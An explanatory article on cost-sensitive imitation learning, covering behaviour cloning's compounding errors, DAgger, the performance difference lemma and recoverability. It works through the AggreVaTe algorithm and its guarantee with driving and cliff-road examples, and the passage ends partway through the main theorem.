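# AggreVaTe and cost-sensitive imitation learning: weighting mistakes by their consequences

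## Imitation learning and how its errors accumulate

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying someone or something that can already do it. It suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to program. Driving is a common example, because millions of people can drive but can't write down the rule that turns what they see into movements of the wheel. The system in training is called the *learner*. The *expert* it copies can be a person, a planner or another program, and need not be perfect.

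Imitation learning usually trains a learner to minimize how often it disagrees with the expert. This treats a harmless disagreement the same as one that wrecks a car. Cost-sensitive imitation learning instead weights each disagreement by the future cost it causes. One such algorithm is AggreVaTe (short for "Aggregate Values to Imitate"), which Ross and Bagnell (2014) introduced in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. It extends DAgger, an earlier method that dealt with a different problem, which is that one error tends to lead to more in a task made of many decisions.

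### A driving task in symbols

Take a car that has to complete one lap of a track and makes a steering decision five times a second. At each decision the car is in some state s: its position, heading and speed or, for a learner with nothing but a camera, the image in front of it. The learner picks an action a, say steer left, go straight or steer right. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. Every decision carries an immediate cost C(s,a) between 0 and 1; here, let it be 1 whenever the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. A lap of 200 seconds contains 1,000 decisions, and that number is the horizon, T. The total cost of a policy is the sum it can expect to run up over the lap:

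J(π) = E[C(s₁,a₁) + C(s₂,a₂) + … + C(s_T,a_T)]

The states in this sum are the ones the car reaches when π controls it, so changing the policy also changes the states. Driving differs in this way from sorting photographs, where a wrong label on one picture has no effect on the next.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning ignores that difference. Engineers record the states the expert visits and the action taken in each, then use ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the action from the state. The simplest measure of fit is the 0-1 imitation loss, which is 1 when the policy disagrees with the expert and 0 when it agrees. In practice engineers minimise a smoother loss, such as the squared error of a steering angle or the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which falls as the policy gives those actions more probability. The survey *Physical AI* (2026)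 sets out the log-likelihood version. All of these losses are averaged over states that the expert reached.

This problem was apparent very early, in work on ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University at the end of the 1980s. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau describes training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images instead of a driver's example. Each image was labelled with the curve that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. The network then drove 400 metres through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau wanted to train on a live driver next, but foresaw that the network would need to see recoveries from mistakes as well as good driving.

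A later paper, Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reports that about five minutes of human driving was enough to train a network to drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. But a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording holds no examples of getting back there. Pomerleau created them with software that shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and corrected the steering label to match. This method works well when one can determine both what the camera would have seen and what the driver would have done, as one can for a van that has drifted half a metre on an empty road.

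### Why small errors grow

Suppose the cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states on the expert's laps. If mistakes were independent, a lap of T decisions would contain about Tε of them. But a driving mistake moves the car to a position where the view is a little unlike anything in the recordings. The policy is more likely to err there, and the next error takes the car even further from the recorded laps.

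In the worst case, the learner never recovers from its first mistake and gets every remaining decision wrong. The first mistake falls on any given step with probability of about ε and leaves, on average, half the lap still to run, so the expected number of mistakes is about T × ε × T/2, which is of the order of T²ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 1/10,000, compounding errors could produce about fifty mistakes per lap, compared with one every ten laps if errors were independent.

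Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on behaviour cloning's extra cost grows with the square of the horizon T. If the cloned policy π has 0-1 loss ε on the expert's states, then J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε, where π_E is the expert's policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this bound is tight, because on some problems a cloned policy's extra cost does grow quadratically in T.

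*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the problem with a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A linear model trained on a human's laps maps a shrunken screenshot to a steering angle. The model fails three or four times a lap, however many laps the human records. Bagnell rules out two common explanations. A linear predictor is adequate for this task, and the model has not overfitted, since its error on held-out data is close to its training error. Ross and colleagues observe that the expert's laps all look much the same, so a hundredth lap adds almost no information about how to recover from mistakes.

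The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. The planner could see the game's internal state and always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned Mario sometimes got stuck against an obstacle, a position the planner had never had to escape.

A learner can also make mistakes because of what it takes as input. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a yellow light. A driver who is braking now was almost certainly braking a moment ago, so a learner that can see its own last action will predict very well by repeating it. If that learner then brakes once by mistake, it will keep braking.

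T²ε is a worst case, and how much error accumulates in practice is less settled than textbook accounts suggest. If the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy and there is plenty of data, ε falls to nearly zero and there is almost no error to compound. Spencer and colleagues found that the benchmarks then common in imitation research were of this easy kind, and that plain behaviour cloning performed excellently on them. They saw this as a fault in the benchmarks, and they have a point, because a test that cloning passes easily is poorly suited to studying why cloning fails.

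When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, errors can grow much faster than quadratically. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a smooth, deterministic learner can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. This holds for any algorithm that learns only from the expert's data. The quadratic bound doesn't help here because it requires the learner to rarely deviate from the expert's exact action, and no learner can match a real-valued steering angle exactly. One way to avoid exponential growth is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) combines it with demonstrations that explore beyond the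 expert's usual path.

Recent robot experiments suggest that compounding errors are worst when demonstrations are few. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trained policies on a simulated furniture-assembly task and varied how many actions the robot carried out before it looked again. With 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert that kept no hidden memory, the robot did best when it committed to four actions at once, which suggests that deciding more often gave errors more chances to compound. The best number of actions changed only slightly between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations. It was affected more by human experts acting on things they remember and the policy cannot see. These experiments tested how long a robot should commit to its plan on one task, and did not measure how many failures compounding errors cause overall.

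### DAgger

Errors would not compound if every policy met the same states in use as in training. One way to arrange this is to train a separate policy for each decision. The first policy learns only the first decision. It then makes that decision, the expert takes over, and the expert's next action is used to train the second policy. The first two policies then run in order before the expert takes over to provide training data for the third, and so on. Later policies learn to recover from the mistakes of earlier ones because they train on the states that those mistakes lead to. But a lap would need 1,000 policies, trained one after another.

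DAgger (for "Dataset Aggregation"), the method of Ross and colleagues, gets a similar effect with a single policy:

1. Record the expert at the task and train a first policy on the recording, exactly as in behaviour cloning.
2. Let the current policy drive.
3. For each state it reaches, have the expert name the action that he or she would have taken. This label goes into the data, while the car carries on with the learner's own action.
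4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

A learner that drifts towards the edge of the track in one round therefore has the expert's advice about the edge in the next. Keeping the old data stops it from forgetting how to drive down the middle. The expert may also make some of the decisions in step 2, because a poor early policy can spend most of its time in states that a better one would never visit. Sharing decisions this way made little difference in Super Mario Bros.

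On the floating track, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. According to Bagnell, DAgger reached nearly zero falls per lap with the same number of expert examples that left the cloned driver falling three or four times. The equal number matters because more labels would help almost any method. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more carefully in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*. They trained a robot to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. The expert was a program that knew every object's position. With 26,373 labels in both cases, the policy succeeded 66.7% of the time when all the labels came from the expert's own runs and 87.8% when the training included states that the learner had reached.

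Online learning, the study of decisions made in rounds, offers an argument that repeated retraining settles down even though each new policy changes the data. In each round i the learner commits to a policy πᵢ and only then finds out its loss ℓᵢ(πᵢ). In DAgger, this loss is the policy's disagreement with the expert in the states that the policy itself visits. A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose average loss over N rounds approaches, as N grows, the average loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight, though its loss in single rounds may still be high. Retraining on all past data has this property when the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. If some policy in the learner's class can match the expert with error ε across all the collected data, the learner's average error must also fall to about ε, so at least one of its policies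 has an error of about ε *in the states that it brings about itself*. Behaviour cloning gives no such assurance. If no policy in the class fits the collected data, the assurance is of little use, but the training error will at least be visibly high.

When the cost is the number of disagreements, this brings the total down from order T²ε to order Tε. For other costs, the guarantee also depends on how much one mistake can add to the cost. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex, but Bagnell reports that the method works remarkably well with them anyway.

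DAgger needs an expert to be available during training. A human labeller has to say how they would steer a car that doesn't respond to their steering, which Spencer and colleagues rightly describe as hard. Practitioners have found ways around this. In the human-gated variant that Zeng and colleagues used, a person reviews the failed runs, marks when to step in, and collects a correction from that point on.

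For road cars, step 2 is the bigger obstacle, because it puts a half-trained policy in traffic. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, moved the whole loop into simulators that the driver-assistance company comma.ai built from recorded driving. One simulator redraws the recorded view from a shifted position, much as ALVINN's software did. It works for shifts of up to about four metres and cannot show how another driver would have reacted to a swerve. The other generates video with a world model, a network that predicts the next camera image from earlier images and the car's motion. A model, rather than a human, labels the new states. It is given the recorded driver's position a few seconds later and supplies actions that steer back towards that position from wherever the learner has strayed. The resulting policy has driven real cars as part of a driver-assistance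 system.

### Putting a price on an action

DAgger determines which states the learner trains on. Measuring how harmful a wrong action is in one of those states requires three more quantities, all defined on the assumption that the expert takes over after that action.

- The *cost-to-go*, Q^E(s,a), is the expected total future cost of taking action a in state s and letting the expert act from then on until the end of the run. It includes the immediate cost of a itself.
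- The *value*, V^E(s), is the expected total future cost when the expert acts from state s on.
- The *advantage* is the difference, A^E(s,a) = Q^E(s,a) − V^E(s): the extra future cost of action a compared with leaving the decision to the expert.

Suppose a fall from the floating track has a cost of 20 steps. Near the edge, a twitch of the wheel toward the outside makes the kart fall, whereas the expert would have stayed on the track and finished the lap at no cost. Then V^E is 0, Q^E is 20 and the advantage of the twitch is 20. In the middle of a wide straight, the expert has time to correct the same twitch, so its advantage is 0.

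Because costs are to be minimised, a *positive* advantage marks an action *worse* than the expert's. The sign is reversed when the goal is to maximise reward, as in much of reinforcement learning. Spencer and colleagues write "(dis)-advantage" for the cost version. A negative value marks an action that improves on the expert's, which is possible whenever the expert is not optimal.

DAgger uses none of these quantities. Its labels record what the expert would have done but not where the other actions would have led, so training counts the twitch at the edge and the twitch on the straight as one disagreement each. This is harmless if the learner can match the expert everywhere. But most learners must make some mistakes, because the model is too small or the camera misses something, and minimizing the number of disagreements does not favor mistakes on the straight over mistakes at the edge.

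## What a single mistake costs

Ross and Bagnell use a road along the edge of a cliff to show what can go wrong when training only counts disagreements with the expert. Suppose a trip takes 100 decisions, and a learner steers over the edge at the first one, where the expert would have stayed on the road. After that, steering makes no difference, and the learner matches the expert by going straight. It ends the trip with one disagreement, or 1%. Another learner stays on the road but wobbles harmlessly three times, and each wobble counts as a disagreement, so its score of 3% looks worse.

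DAgger can underweight a fatal mistake because a learner that wrecks the car goes on to collect states where the expert is easy to match. Behaviour cloning trains only on the expert's trips, so it gives no easy marks after a crash, but it still counts the fatal turn as one error among many. Ross and Bagnell propose training on the expert's cost-to-go instead. They suggest that even a crude estimate may help, such as a rule that assigns a very high cost to driving off a cliff.

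### Deriving the price

The right price for each error comes from comparing the learner's total cost with the expert's, handing the trip over one decision at a time. Let π_t be the policy in which the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. Then π₀ is the expert driving all the way, and π_T is the learner driving all the way. The difference between their costs splits into T steps:

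J(π) − J(π_E) = [J(π₁) − J(π₀)] + [J(π₂) − J(π₁)] + … + [J(π_T) − J(π_{T−1})]

Every term except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the two sides are equal.

Now take one bracket, J(π_t) − J(π_{t−1}). The learner makes the first t − 1 decisions under both policies, so both reach decision t in the same states with the same probabilities, and have run up the same expected cost on the way. At decision t, one policy takes the learner's action a and the other leaves the choice to the expert. After that the expert drives in both cases. The expected cost from decision t onwards is therefore Q^E(s,a) under the first policy and V^E(s) under the second, and the difference is the advantage A^E(s,a). Adding up the brackets gives

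J(π) − J(π_E) = E[A^E(s₁,a₁)] + E[A^E(s₂,a₂)] + … + E[A^E(s_T,a_T)]

where the states and actions are those of a trip that the learner drives. This is the *performance difference lemma*. Ross and Bagnell prove it in this way, and Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, trace it to work by Howard in 1960 and by Kakade and Langford in 2002. It is an exact equation, and it holds for any learner and any expert, good or bad.

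In the cliff road example, suppose each decision made off the road has a cost of 1. The fatal turn leaves the car off the road for the remaining 99 decisions, so its advantage is 99. Every later decision has an advantage of 0, because the expert could not get the car back up either. Each wobble by the learner that wobbled three times also has an advantage of 0. Weighting mistakes by advantage therefore ranks that learner above the one that went off the cliff, and assigns the whole loss to the turn that caused it.

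These advantages add up to the exact cost of the learner's mistakes, even though each one assumes that the expert takes over after the mistake, which never happens in real use. The sum is exact because the lemma includes a separate term for each failure to recover. For example, a learner might veer onto gravel, where each decision has a cost of 1, and take ten decisions to steer back when the expert would need only one. Veering off has an advantage of 1, because even the expert would spend one decision on the gravel. Each of the learner's nine decisions to stay there adds another 1, so the advantages total 10, the same as the cost of the ten decisions on gravel.

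The sum has to run over the states the learner visits. Swapping the two policies in the lemma gives a sum over the expert's states, but its costs-to-go assume that the *learner* drives on after each decision. A recording of the expert's trips is therefore not enough to calculate a learner's cost, even if it includes the expert's cost-to-go for every action.

### Two learners on one road

A small example shows how far the count of errors and their total price can diverge. A trip has 99 decisions on open road, followed by one at the edge of a cliff. An error on the open road costs 1, and the driver corrects it at once, so it doesn't affect later decisions. An error at the edge costs 1,000. (The units are arbitrary here, and the limit of 1 per decision no longer applies.) Two learners are available:

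| | Learner 1 | Learner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on open road | 1% | 5% |
| Error rate at the edge | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected disagreements per trip | 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.00 | 4.95 + 0.001 = 4.951 |
| Expected extra cost per trip | 0.99 + 10 = 10.99 | 4.95 + 1 = 5.95 |

Learner 1 disagrees with the expert about a fifth as often as Learner 2, so the 0-1 loss favours it. But Learner 1 goes over the cliff once in 100 trips, compared with once in 1,000 for Learner 2, and its extra cost is nearly twice as high. The log-likelihood loss also favours Learner 1. If the error rates are the probabilities that each policy gives to the wrong action, the log loss per trip is about 1.0 for Learner 1 and 5.1 for Learner 2.

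The estimated cost of a fall doesn't have to be very accurate to reverse this choice. The two learners have equal cost when an error at the edge costs 440, and Learner 2 is better at any higher value. An engineer who guessed 500 instead of 1,000 would still choose correctly, but one who guessed 100 would not. This supports Ross and Bagnell's suggestion about crude estimates, provided they are roughly the right size.

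### Recoverability

The lemma also shows when counting errors is good enough. Suppose that no action in any state has an advantage greater than some number u. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the learner pays nothing when it agrees and at most u when it disagrees. If it disagrees in a fraction ε of the states it visits, it makes Tε errors per trip on average, so

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε

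Ross and colleagues showed that DAgger's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most roughly uTε, where T is the number of decisions, ε is the learner's error rate, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Some papers write μ instead of u. A task with a small u is called *recoverable*, because the expert can correct a mistake at little extra cost. When each decision costs at most 1, u can't be larger than T. If u equals T, the bound is T²ε, which is no better than the bound for behaviour cloning.

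Spencer and colleagues compare three small decision problems to show how much the cost of a mistake depends on recovery. Each problem has one free state, and every decision made in any other state costs 1. The expert stays in the free state and would return to it if it ever left. With T = 1,000 and ε = 1/10,000 again, the learner makes an average of one error in ten trips.

If one correct action leads back to the free state, u is 1 and DAgger's extra cost is of order Tε, or about 0.1 per trip. A cloned policy can still have a cost of order T²ε, because it has seen no recoveries. If the return takes k steps, DAgger's extra cost rises to order kTε, which is about 2 when k is 20. If there is no way back, every method can have a cost of order T²ε, here about 100, and the expert advice that DAgger collects in the bad states no longer helps.

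In the one-step problem, every error costs 1, so the total cost equals the number of errors and weighting would add nothing. In the problem with no way back, errors differ in cost only because earlier ones spoil more of the trip. Weighting can help most on tasks that mix minor errors with ruinous ones. The bound uTε is not very informative on those tasks, because a single bad state sets u for the whole trip. On the road with 99 ordinary decisions and one cliff edge, u is 1,000. The bound is 1,000 for Learner 1 and 4,951 for Learner 2, while their true extra costs are 10.99 and 5.95. The bound is far too high for both learners and ranks them in the wrong order. AggreVaTe's guarantee avoids this by using the average cost of the learner's errors instead of the worst one.

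Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, point out that recoverability, which requires that no wrong action does much damage, often fails in risk-sensitive tasks. In their method, the expert takes control during training only when the learner is about to take an action whose advantage exceeds a threshold p. If this happens in a fraction q of states, and the trained policy errs in a fraction ε of the cases it learned from, the extra cost is at most pT + qεT². The first term covers the small mistakes that the expert lets pass. The second grows with the square of T but shrinks as q falls, so the bound depends on how often the learner is about to take a seriously harmful action. When p is 0, the expert is always in control and the method becomes behaviour cloning. In a driving simulator and on Atari games, the method came close to the expert's performance while using much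 less of the expert's time than earlier methods.

### Learners that can copy the expert

A learner that copies the expert perfectly gains nothing from weighting mistakes by their consequences, because every advantage in the lemma is zero. The case for weighting therefore depends on how often learners have to make mistakes, and recent theory suggests this is less often than the T²ε bound implies.

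Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the log-likelihood loss, on the assumption that the class of policies the learner can choose from includes the expert's own. Theorists call this assumption *realizability*. Let n be the number of recorded trips, |Π| the number of policies in the class and R the highest total cost a trip can have. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

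J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon T affects the extra cost only through R. If each decision can have a cost of up to 1, R equals T, and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The proof is based on whole trips instead of single decisions. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, its trip is like one the expert might have driven. The chance that a trip contains at least one disagreement is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert is driving, and training on the expert's trips can reduce it directly. A trip has no extra cost without a disagreement and at most R extra with one. The log loss suits this approach because its sum over a trip is the negative log-probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising it is a standard way to fit a distribution over trips, and the error of the fit falls in proportion to 1/n however long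 the trips are.

This is consistent with the older T²ε bound, which describes what a given error rate per decision can lead to. Foster and colleagues show that, under realizability, the error rate can fall far enough to make up for a long horizon.

They also show that interaction can't improve on this in general. For any imitation method, interactive or not, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where the extra cost is at least a constant times T/n, even though no single mistake costs more than 1. DAgger still has an advantage when the learner has a separate policy for each decision, but almost all practical systems use one network for every decision. Experts who act at random are harder to copy, with the extra cost falling only with the square root of n, and interaction doesn't remove that difficulty either.

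In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly. The learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon when the task was to make a simulated figure walk or to play the Atari game Beamrider, but it did when the task was to close brackets in the right order. The researchers attributed this growth to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the sequences got longer.

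The guarantee is weaker on a road with a cliff, because R includes the cost of going over the edge. The trip with 99 ordinary decisions and one at the edge can cost up to 1,099. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the bound drops below Learner 2's extra cost of 5.95 only after about 26,000 recorded trips. This is a worst case, so a real learner might do well much sooner. But until there is plenty of data, even a learner that could copy the expert will make some mistakes, and it matters where on the road it makes them.

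Foster and colleagues give an example of this with only two decisions, where the expert's first decision is random in a very complicated way. Copying that decision closely takes a huge number of trips. But a learner that is told the advantage of each action in the states it visits, as in AggreVaTe, can match the expert's performance after a handful. DAgger-style labels without advantages aren't enough here, and neither are recorded trips labelled with advantages. Earlier theory had shown only that AggreVaTe was no worse than DAgger. The researchers describe a closely related construction as "somewhat contrived", and this example doesn't establish how often real tasks have the same structure. Still, it shows that advantages can help even a learner that is fully capable of copying the expert.

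### Paying per label

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, accept the result of Foster and colleagues but object to counting whole trips, because someone who labels a trip for DAgger has to judge every state in it. They count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy, asks the expert about one randomly chosen state from the trip, and updates the policy before asking about another. Each new state therefore comes from a policy that has already been trained on the previous answer.

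With N such labels, the extra cost is at most of order uT log|Π| / N. To compare this with cloning, suppose a label given on request is w times as expensive as one from a recording. The same budget then buys wN/T recorded trips, and cloning's guarantee becomes of order RT log|Π| / (wN). Stagger has the better guarantee when w is well below R/u. If a trip can cost up to 1,000 and the worst single mistake costs 20, interaction is worthwhile as long as the price of a requested label is much less than that of 50 recorded ones. On the road with the cliff edge, R/u is only about 1.1, so by this measure interaction has almost no advantage.

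Li and Zhang tested Stagger on four simulated robots, in runs of 1,000 decisions. On several tasks it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier ones. They also combined recordings with labels, first ruling out every policy that disagrees with the recordings and then asking for labels to choose among the rest. On some tasks, at some prices per label, the combination did better than either source alone.

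These results concern learning through interaction with an expert. Like DAgger, Stagger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, and recoverability appears only in the guarantee, as a bound on how much damage an error can do. When a single mistake can be disastrous, the guarantee is poor because it treats every error as if it were the worst one. A method that weighs errors individually might still do well on such a task.

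### Learners that cannot copy the expert

Realizability is a strong assumption outside the laboratory. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why it fails. A human driver can read a traffic officer's hand signals, but a self-driving car may not be able to. A walking robot often learns from a simulated expert with information about the terrain that the robot can't sense. A humanoid robot doesn't have a human's joints, and even two robots of the same model come to differ as their parts wear. More data can't remove the resulting errors, because no policy available to the learner would avoid them. Theorists call this situation *misspecification*.

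The reassuring result about cloning then no longer holds. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a learner reproduces the expert's distribution over whole runs. They found cases in which the learner's class contains a policy close to the expert, but minimising the log loss selects one whose error is larger by a factor of order T. Changing the loss is of limited help. They prove that any method that adds up per-decision losses, including those used in interactive imitation, can be worse than the best available policy by the same factor. A method that compares whole runs can avoid the problem in principle, but is impractical to compute.

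That barrier applies when the goal is to resemble the expert, so that a harmless departure counts as much as a fatal one. Matching the expert's performance may be easier. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) shows that for language models, theories based on the distance between learner and expert can be far too pessimistic when the learner is limited, because a learner can be very unlike the expert and still give good answers. Any theory that explains such a learner's success has to take the reward into account.

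Their experiments also show how much imitation depends on whether the student is able to copy the expert. They improved a language model with reinforcement learning and used the result as the expert. The student was a copy of the original model, so it could certainly represent the expert. On arithmetic puzzles and school mathematics problems, training the student on the expert's recorded answers was enough to match the expert. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the expert's probabilities for them, brought no further gain. When the recorded answers came from a much stronger model instead, the student fell well short of that model.

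Zhang and colleagues also prove that a limited learner can fail to learn from recordings of an expert even in a task with a single decision, where errors can't compound. The expert may rarely give the kind of answer the learner can learn, so the recordings contain almost no examples of it. For instance, if a strong mathematician always uses a technique that is beyond a student, the student won't learn a longer, simpler solution from the mathematician's work, even if one exists.

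Viano and colleagues come closest to isolating the benefit of knowing each action's future cost. An expert often has habits that don't affect the outcome, such as choosing between two equally good lanes by some complicated preference. A policy that copies the expert has to reproduce that preference, while a table of future costs only has to record that the lanes are equally good. Viano and colleagues prove that a learner that can consult the expert during its own runs needs a model that can represent the expert's cost-to-go, but not one that can represent the expert's policy. Learning from recordings alone doesn't allow this without further assumptions. In simulated control tasks, their algorithm OVI did better than both cloning and DAgger, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. OVI has to infer the costs from the expert's actions, so the comparison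 doesn't show how much a learner would gain from being given them.

Even a powerful learner can do poorly when it learns from recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues identified a problem with continuous actions, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers another, experts whose advice is noisy. The data needed to learn from recordings of such an expert can grow exponentially with the horizon, and interacting with the expert avoids this.

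Most of this work compares learning from recordings with learning through interaction. That comparison doesn't require weighting mistakes by cost, so it supports weighting only indirectly. Weighting matters when the learner has to make some errors and those errors differ in cost. Otherwise, counting disagreements with the expert is an adequate guide. A limited network driving near a cliff meets both conditions. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues add that a learner in this position has to interact with its environment to find out which of its mistakes are costly.

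## The AggreVaTe algorithm and its guarantee

AggreVaTe measures the cost of a mistake by having the learner make it and letting the expert finish the run. It keeps the outline of DAgger, but the expert takes over once per run, sometimes just after a bad mistake, instead of naming an action for every state. The cost of the rest of the run becomes the training data.

### One round of training

Take a road of T = 100 decisions and a half-trained policy. Ross and Bagnell collect one piece of data like this:

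1. Pick a time t between 1 and 100 at random, with every value equally likely.
2. Start a new trip and let the current policy make the first t − 1 decisions.
3. At decision t, try some action a. It need not be one that the learner or the expert would choose.
4. Hand control to the expert for the rest of the trip.
5. Add up the cost from decision t to the end, call the total Q̂, and record it with the state, the time and the action.

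Q̂ estimates the cost-to-go Q^E(s,a). It is noisy, because traffic can make the same action in the same state turn out differently, but it is right on average. After m such trips, the engineer adds the new records to those from all earlier rounds, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and starts the next round with that policy driving. In the first round the learner has not been trained yet, so the expert also drives before time t.

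The record includes the time because an action's advantage depends on how many decisions remain. The fatal turn that had an advantage of 99 at the first of 100 decisions would have one of only 4 at decision 96. Drawing t at random spreads the records evenly over the trip, to match the performance difference lemma, which has one term for each decision.

It matters whether the expert or the learner acts before the trial action. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) calls the part before the trial action the *roll-in* and the part after it the *roll-out*, and shows what can go wrong if the expert does both. Its example has two decisions. The expert always starts with action a, but action b would be just as good if followed by the right second action, which the expert knows. When the expert does the roll-in, a run reaches the state after b only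 by using its trial action on b, and the expert then makes the second decision correctly. The data therefore show the same cost for a and b, and include no trials in the state after b. A learner can choose b, get a perfect training score, and then have to guess the second action. If the learner does the roll-in instead, some runs reach the state after b before the trial action, so the cost of the wrong second action appears in the data.

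Ross and Bagnell optionally let the expert make some of the roll-in decisions. In round i, the expert makes each one with probability βᵢ, which has to shrink at least as fast as (1 − α)^(i−1) for some constant α. With α = 1/2, the expert makes all the roll-in decisions in the first round, half in the second and a quarter in the third. The default is α = 1, where the expert makes none after the first round. DAgger has the same option, and Ross and colleagues report that this default often works best in practice.

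After N rounds, the engineer tests all the policies on fresh trips and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The last policy may not be the best, since individual rounds can go badly. Testing takes many trips when the worst mistakes are rare. In the earlier cliff-road example, Learner 1 goes over the edge once in 100 trips and Learner 2 once in 1,000, so telling them apart reliably would take hundreds of test trips with each.

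### Turning costs into a policy

If a simulator can return to a saved state, the engineer can try every action there and let the expert finish each time. Each record then contains a cost for every action. Training on these records is *cost-sensitive classification*, in which each wrong answer has its own cost for each example. The new policy is the one in the learner's class Π whose choices have the lowest total cost over all the recorded states.

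Suppose a car's camera sees the same fog in 100 recorded states. In 95 of them the road ahead is straight, the expert keeps up speed, and braking would cost 1 extra. In the other five there is a bend at the cliff edge. The expert brakes there, and keeping up speed would cost 1,000 extra. The rest of the trip costs the expert 10 from a straight stretch and 30 from a bend. The learner can't tell these states apart, so it has to do the same thing in all of them:

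| | Keep speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the expert | 5 | 95 |
| Total cost-to-go, Q^E | 95 × 10 + 5 × 1,030 = 6,100 | 95 × 11 + 5 × 30 = 1,195 |
| Total advantage, A^E | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 | 95 × 1 = 95 |

Keeping up speed scores better under DAgger's count of disagreements, and braking scores better under AggreVaTe's costs. The last two rows also show why it doesn't matter whether training minimises the cost-to-go or the advantage. The two differ by V^E(s), which depends on the state but not on the learner's action. Over these 100 states, it adds 95 × 10 + 5 × 30 = 1,100 to both columns. For a fixed dataset, V^E adds the same amount to every policy's total, so it can't change their order. Chang and colleagues instead subtract the cost of the best available action, which leaves the order unchanged for the same reason.

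Finding the policy with the exact minimum cost can take too much computation, especially when the class of policies is infinite. Engineers usually minimise a smoother upper bound on the cost instead, as a weighted support vector machine does, or convert the problem to ranking or regression.

Regression also works when each record has the cost of only one action, which is the usual situation in imitation learning. The engineer fits a model that predicts Q̂ from the state, the time and the action by minimising squared error. The policy then takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. In the fog, a good model would predict the average costs, 61 for keeping up speed and about 12 for braking, and the car would brake.

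With regression, the choice between cost-to-go and advantage does affect the fit. A model that overestimates the cost of both actions by 50 still picks the right one, but its squared error is 2,500. A small model may therefore use much of its capacity to predict the cost that both actions share over the rest of the trip, which doesn't affect the decision. Predicting advantages avoids this but requires an estimate of V^E(s), which can mean a second roll-out from the same state with the expert choosing the action at time t.

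Another approach, called importance weighting, divides the cost of the action tried by the probability of trying it and records zero for the other actions. This gives the right totals on average, but a single record can be misleading. If a trial of braking costs 11, and braking and keeping up speed were equally likely to be tried, the record becomes 22 for braking and 0 for keeping up speed, as though keeping up speed had no cost. Using advantages would shrink the 22 to 2, so subtracting V^E again makes the data less noisy without changing which policy is best on average.

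The engineer must also decide which action to try. Ross and Bagnell suggest choosing uniformly at random, which they describe as simple and effective but inefficient. Contextual bandit algorithms, which use the results of earlier trials to pick the next action, might need far fewer trials. Most of them also try to avoid bad actions during the trials, but Ross and Bagnell care only about the final policy. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real cliff road the trial actions would be the most dangerous part of training.

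### The main guarantee

Ross and Bagnell's first theorem assumes that each round collects unlimited data. After N rounds, the best policy π̂ satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π_E) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + O(Q_max T log T / (αN))

The terms added to the expert's cost have these meanings:

- **ε_class** measures the limits of the learner's policy class. Take the single policy in Π that does best on the states from all N rounds together. ε_class is the average amount per decision by which its actions cost more than the cheapest ones, with the expert finishing the trip in either case.
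- **ε_regret** is the average amount per decision by which the policies used in the N rounds did worse than that best single policy. With a no-regret learner, it goes to zero as N grows.
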